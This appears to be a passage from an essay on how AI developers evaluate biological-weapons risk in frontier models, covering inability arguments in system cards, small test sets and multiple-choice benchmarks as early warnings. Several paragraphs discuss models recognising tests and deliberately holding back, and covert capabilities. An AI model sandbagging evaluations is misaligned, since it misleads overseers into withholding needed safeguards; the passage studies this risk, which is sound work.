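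Anthropic had added these safeguards because it could no longer argue that Claude Opus 4 was unable to help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It said that "clearly ruling out" this risk was not possible, but did not say that the model could provide such help. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when its *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turn on the corresponding safeguards.

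Developers still make inability arguments, but about more demanding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, treats the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. The summary bases the judgment about new weapons on persistent weaknesses that limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. It also says that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one that Anthropic had already judged below the capability level for new weapons.

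This is stronger evidence than a low exam score, because the weaknesses concern the kind of help the threat would require. But the argument still depends on the elicitation premise, because a weakness that better tools or an expert's corrections could remove would not keep the model below the threshold for long.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has separate sets of evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's decision to classify both models as High. In practice, the decision not to classify them as Critical rests on a claim that they lack some capability.

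Mowshowitz notes that the new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the tests for the High level, and worries that they may have recognised the tests and held back. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on three of SecureBio's tests and did worse on two. A small drop doesn't matter at the High level, because OpenAI applies that level's safeguards anyway. But if a model held back on the tests for the Critical level, its developer could wrongly conclude that it needed no further safeguards.

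OpenAI now tests models in a range of formats. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists an open-ended test on laboratory protocols, a virology test in which the model selects several statements, and tasks in which it predicts the results of experiments. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes three newer evaluations. In one, a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The other two test whether it can develop new computational methods and carry out laboratory work in a simulation.

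The prediction test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have learned the answers from its training text. But 21 results are too few to measure accuracy well. If a model predicted half of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory, and a safety case would need many more results.

Google DeepMind relied most on question-and-answer tests in the 2025 count. SecureBio's review of that year lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the developers that had cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks. A fault in those few tests could therefore affect the safety arguments of several companies.

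Inability arguments also appear outside biology. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models will not cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, partly because they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Both are doubts about elicitation, and harder questions would not remove them.

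### Multiple choice as an early warning

The best argument for keeping multiple-choice tests is that they are quick enough to run often. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Nobody could have recruited 153 beginners and observed them in a laboratory in that time. Even the human baselines for *ABC-Bench* took experts 175 hours.

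Benchmarks are also the only type of biological-risk evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies, according to Ho and Berg. They suggest running more expensive laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for each new model. Multiple-choice tests could then show when a model has changed enough to justify a study ahead of schedule.

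Answer options make questions easier, but this matters less when the test serves as an early warning. The warning threshold should be low because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing for the developer, while a missed danger could lead to deaths. A score above the threshold should lead to written tests, complete tasks and trials with people. A score below it should not count as evidence of safety unless the testers have also ruled out refusals and poor elicitation as causes.

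The warning is no longer much use for the strongest models, which passed the expert baselines some time ago. It can't show whether they have moved from helping with known weapons to helping with new ones. It is still useful for smaller models, models whose developers publish no biological tests, and models trained on text without dangerous material. If a new model scores much lower than its predecessor, testers also have a reason to read its answers and find out whether it has lost the knowledge, refused to use it or deliberately answered badly.
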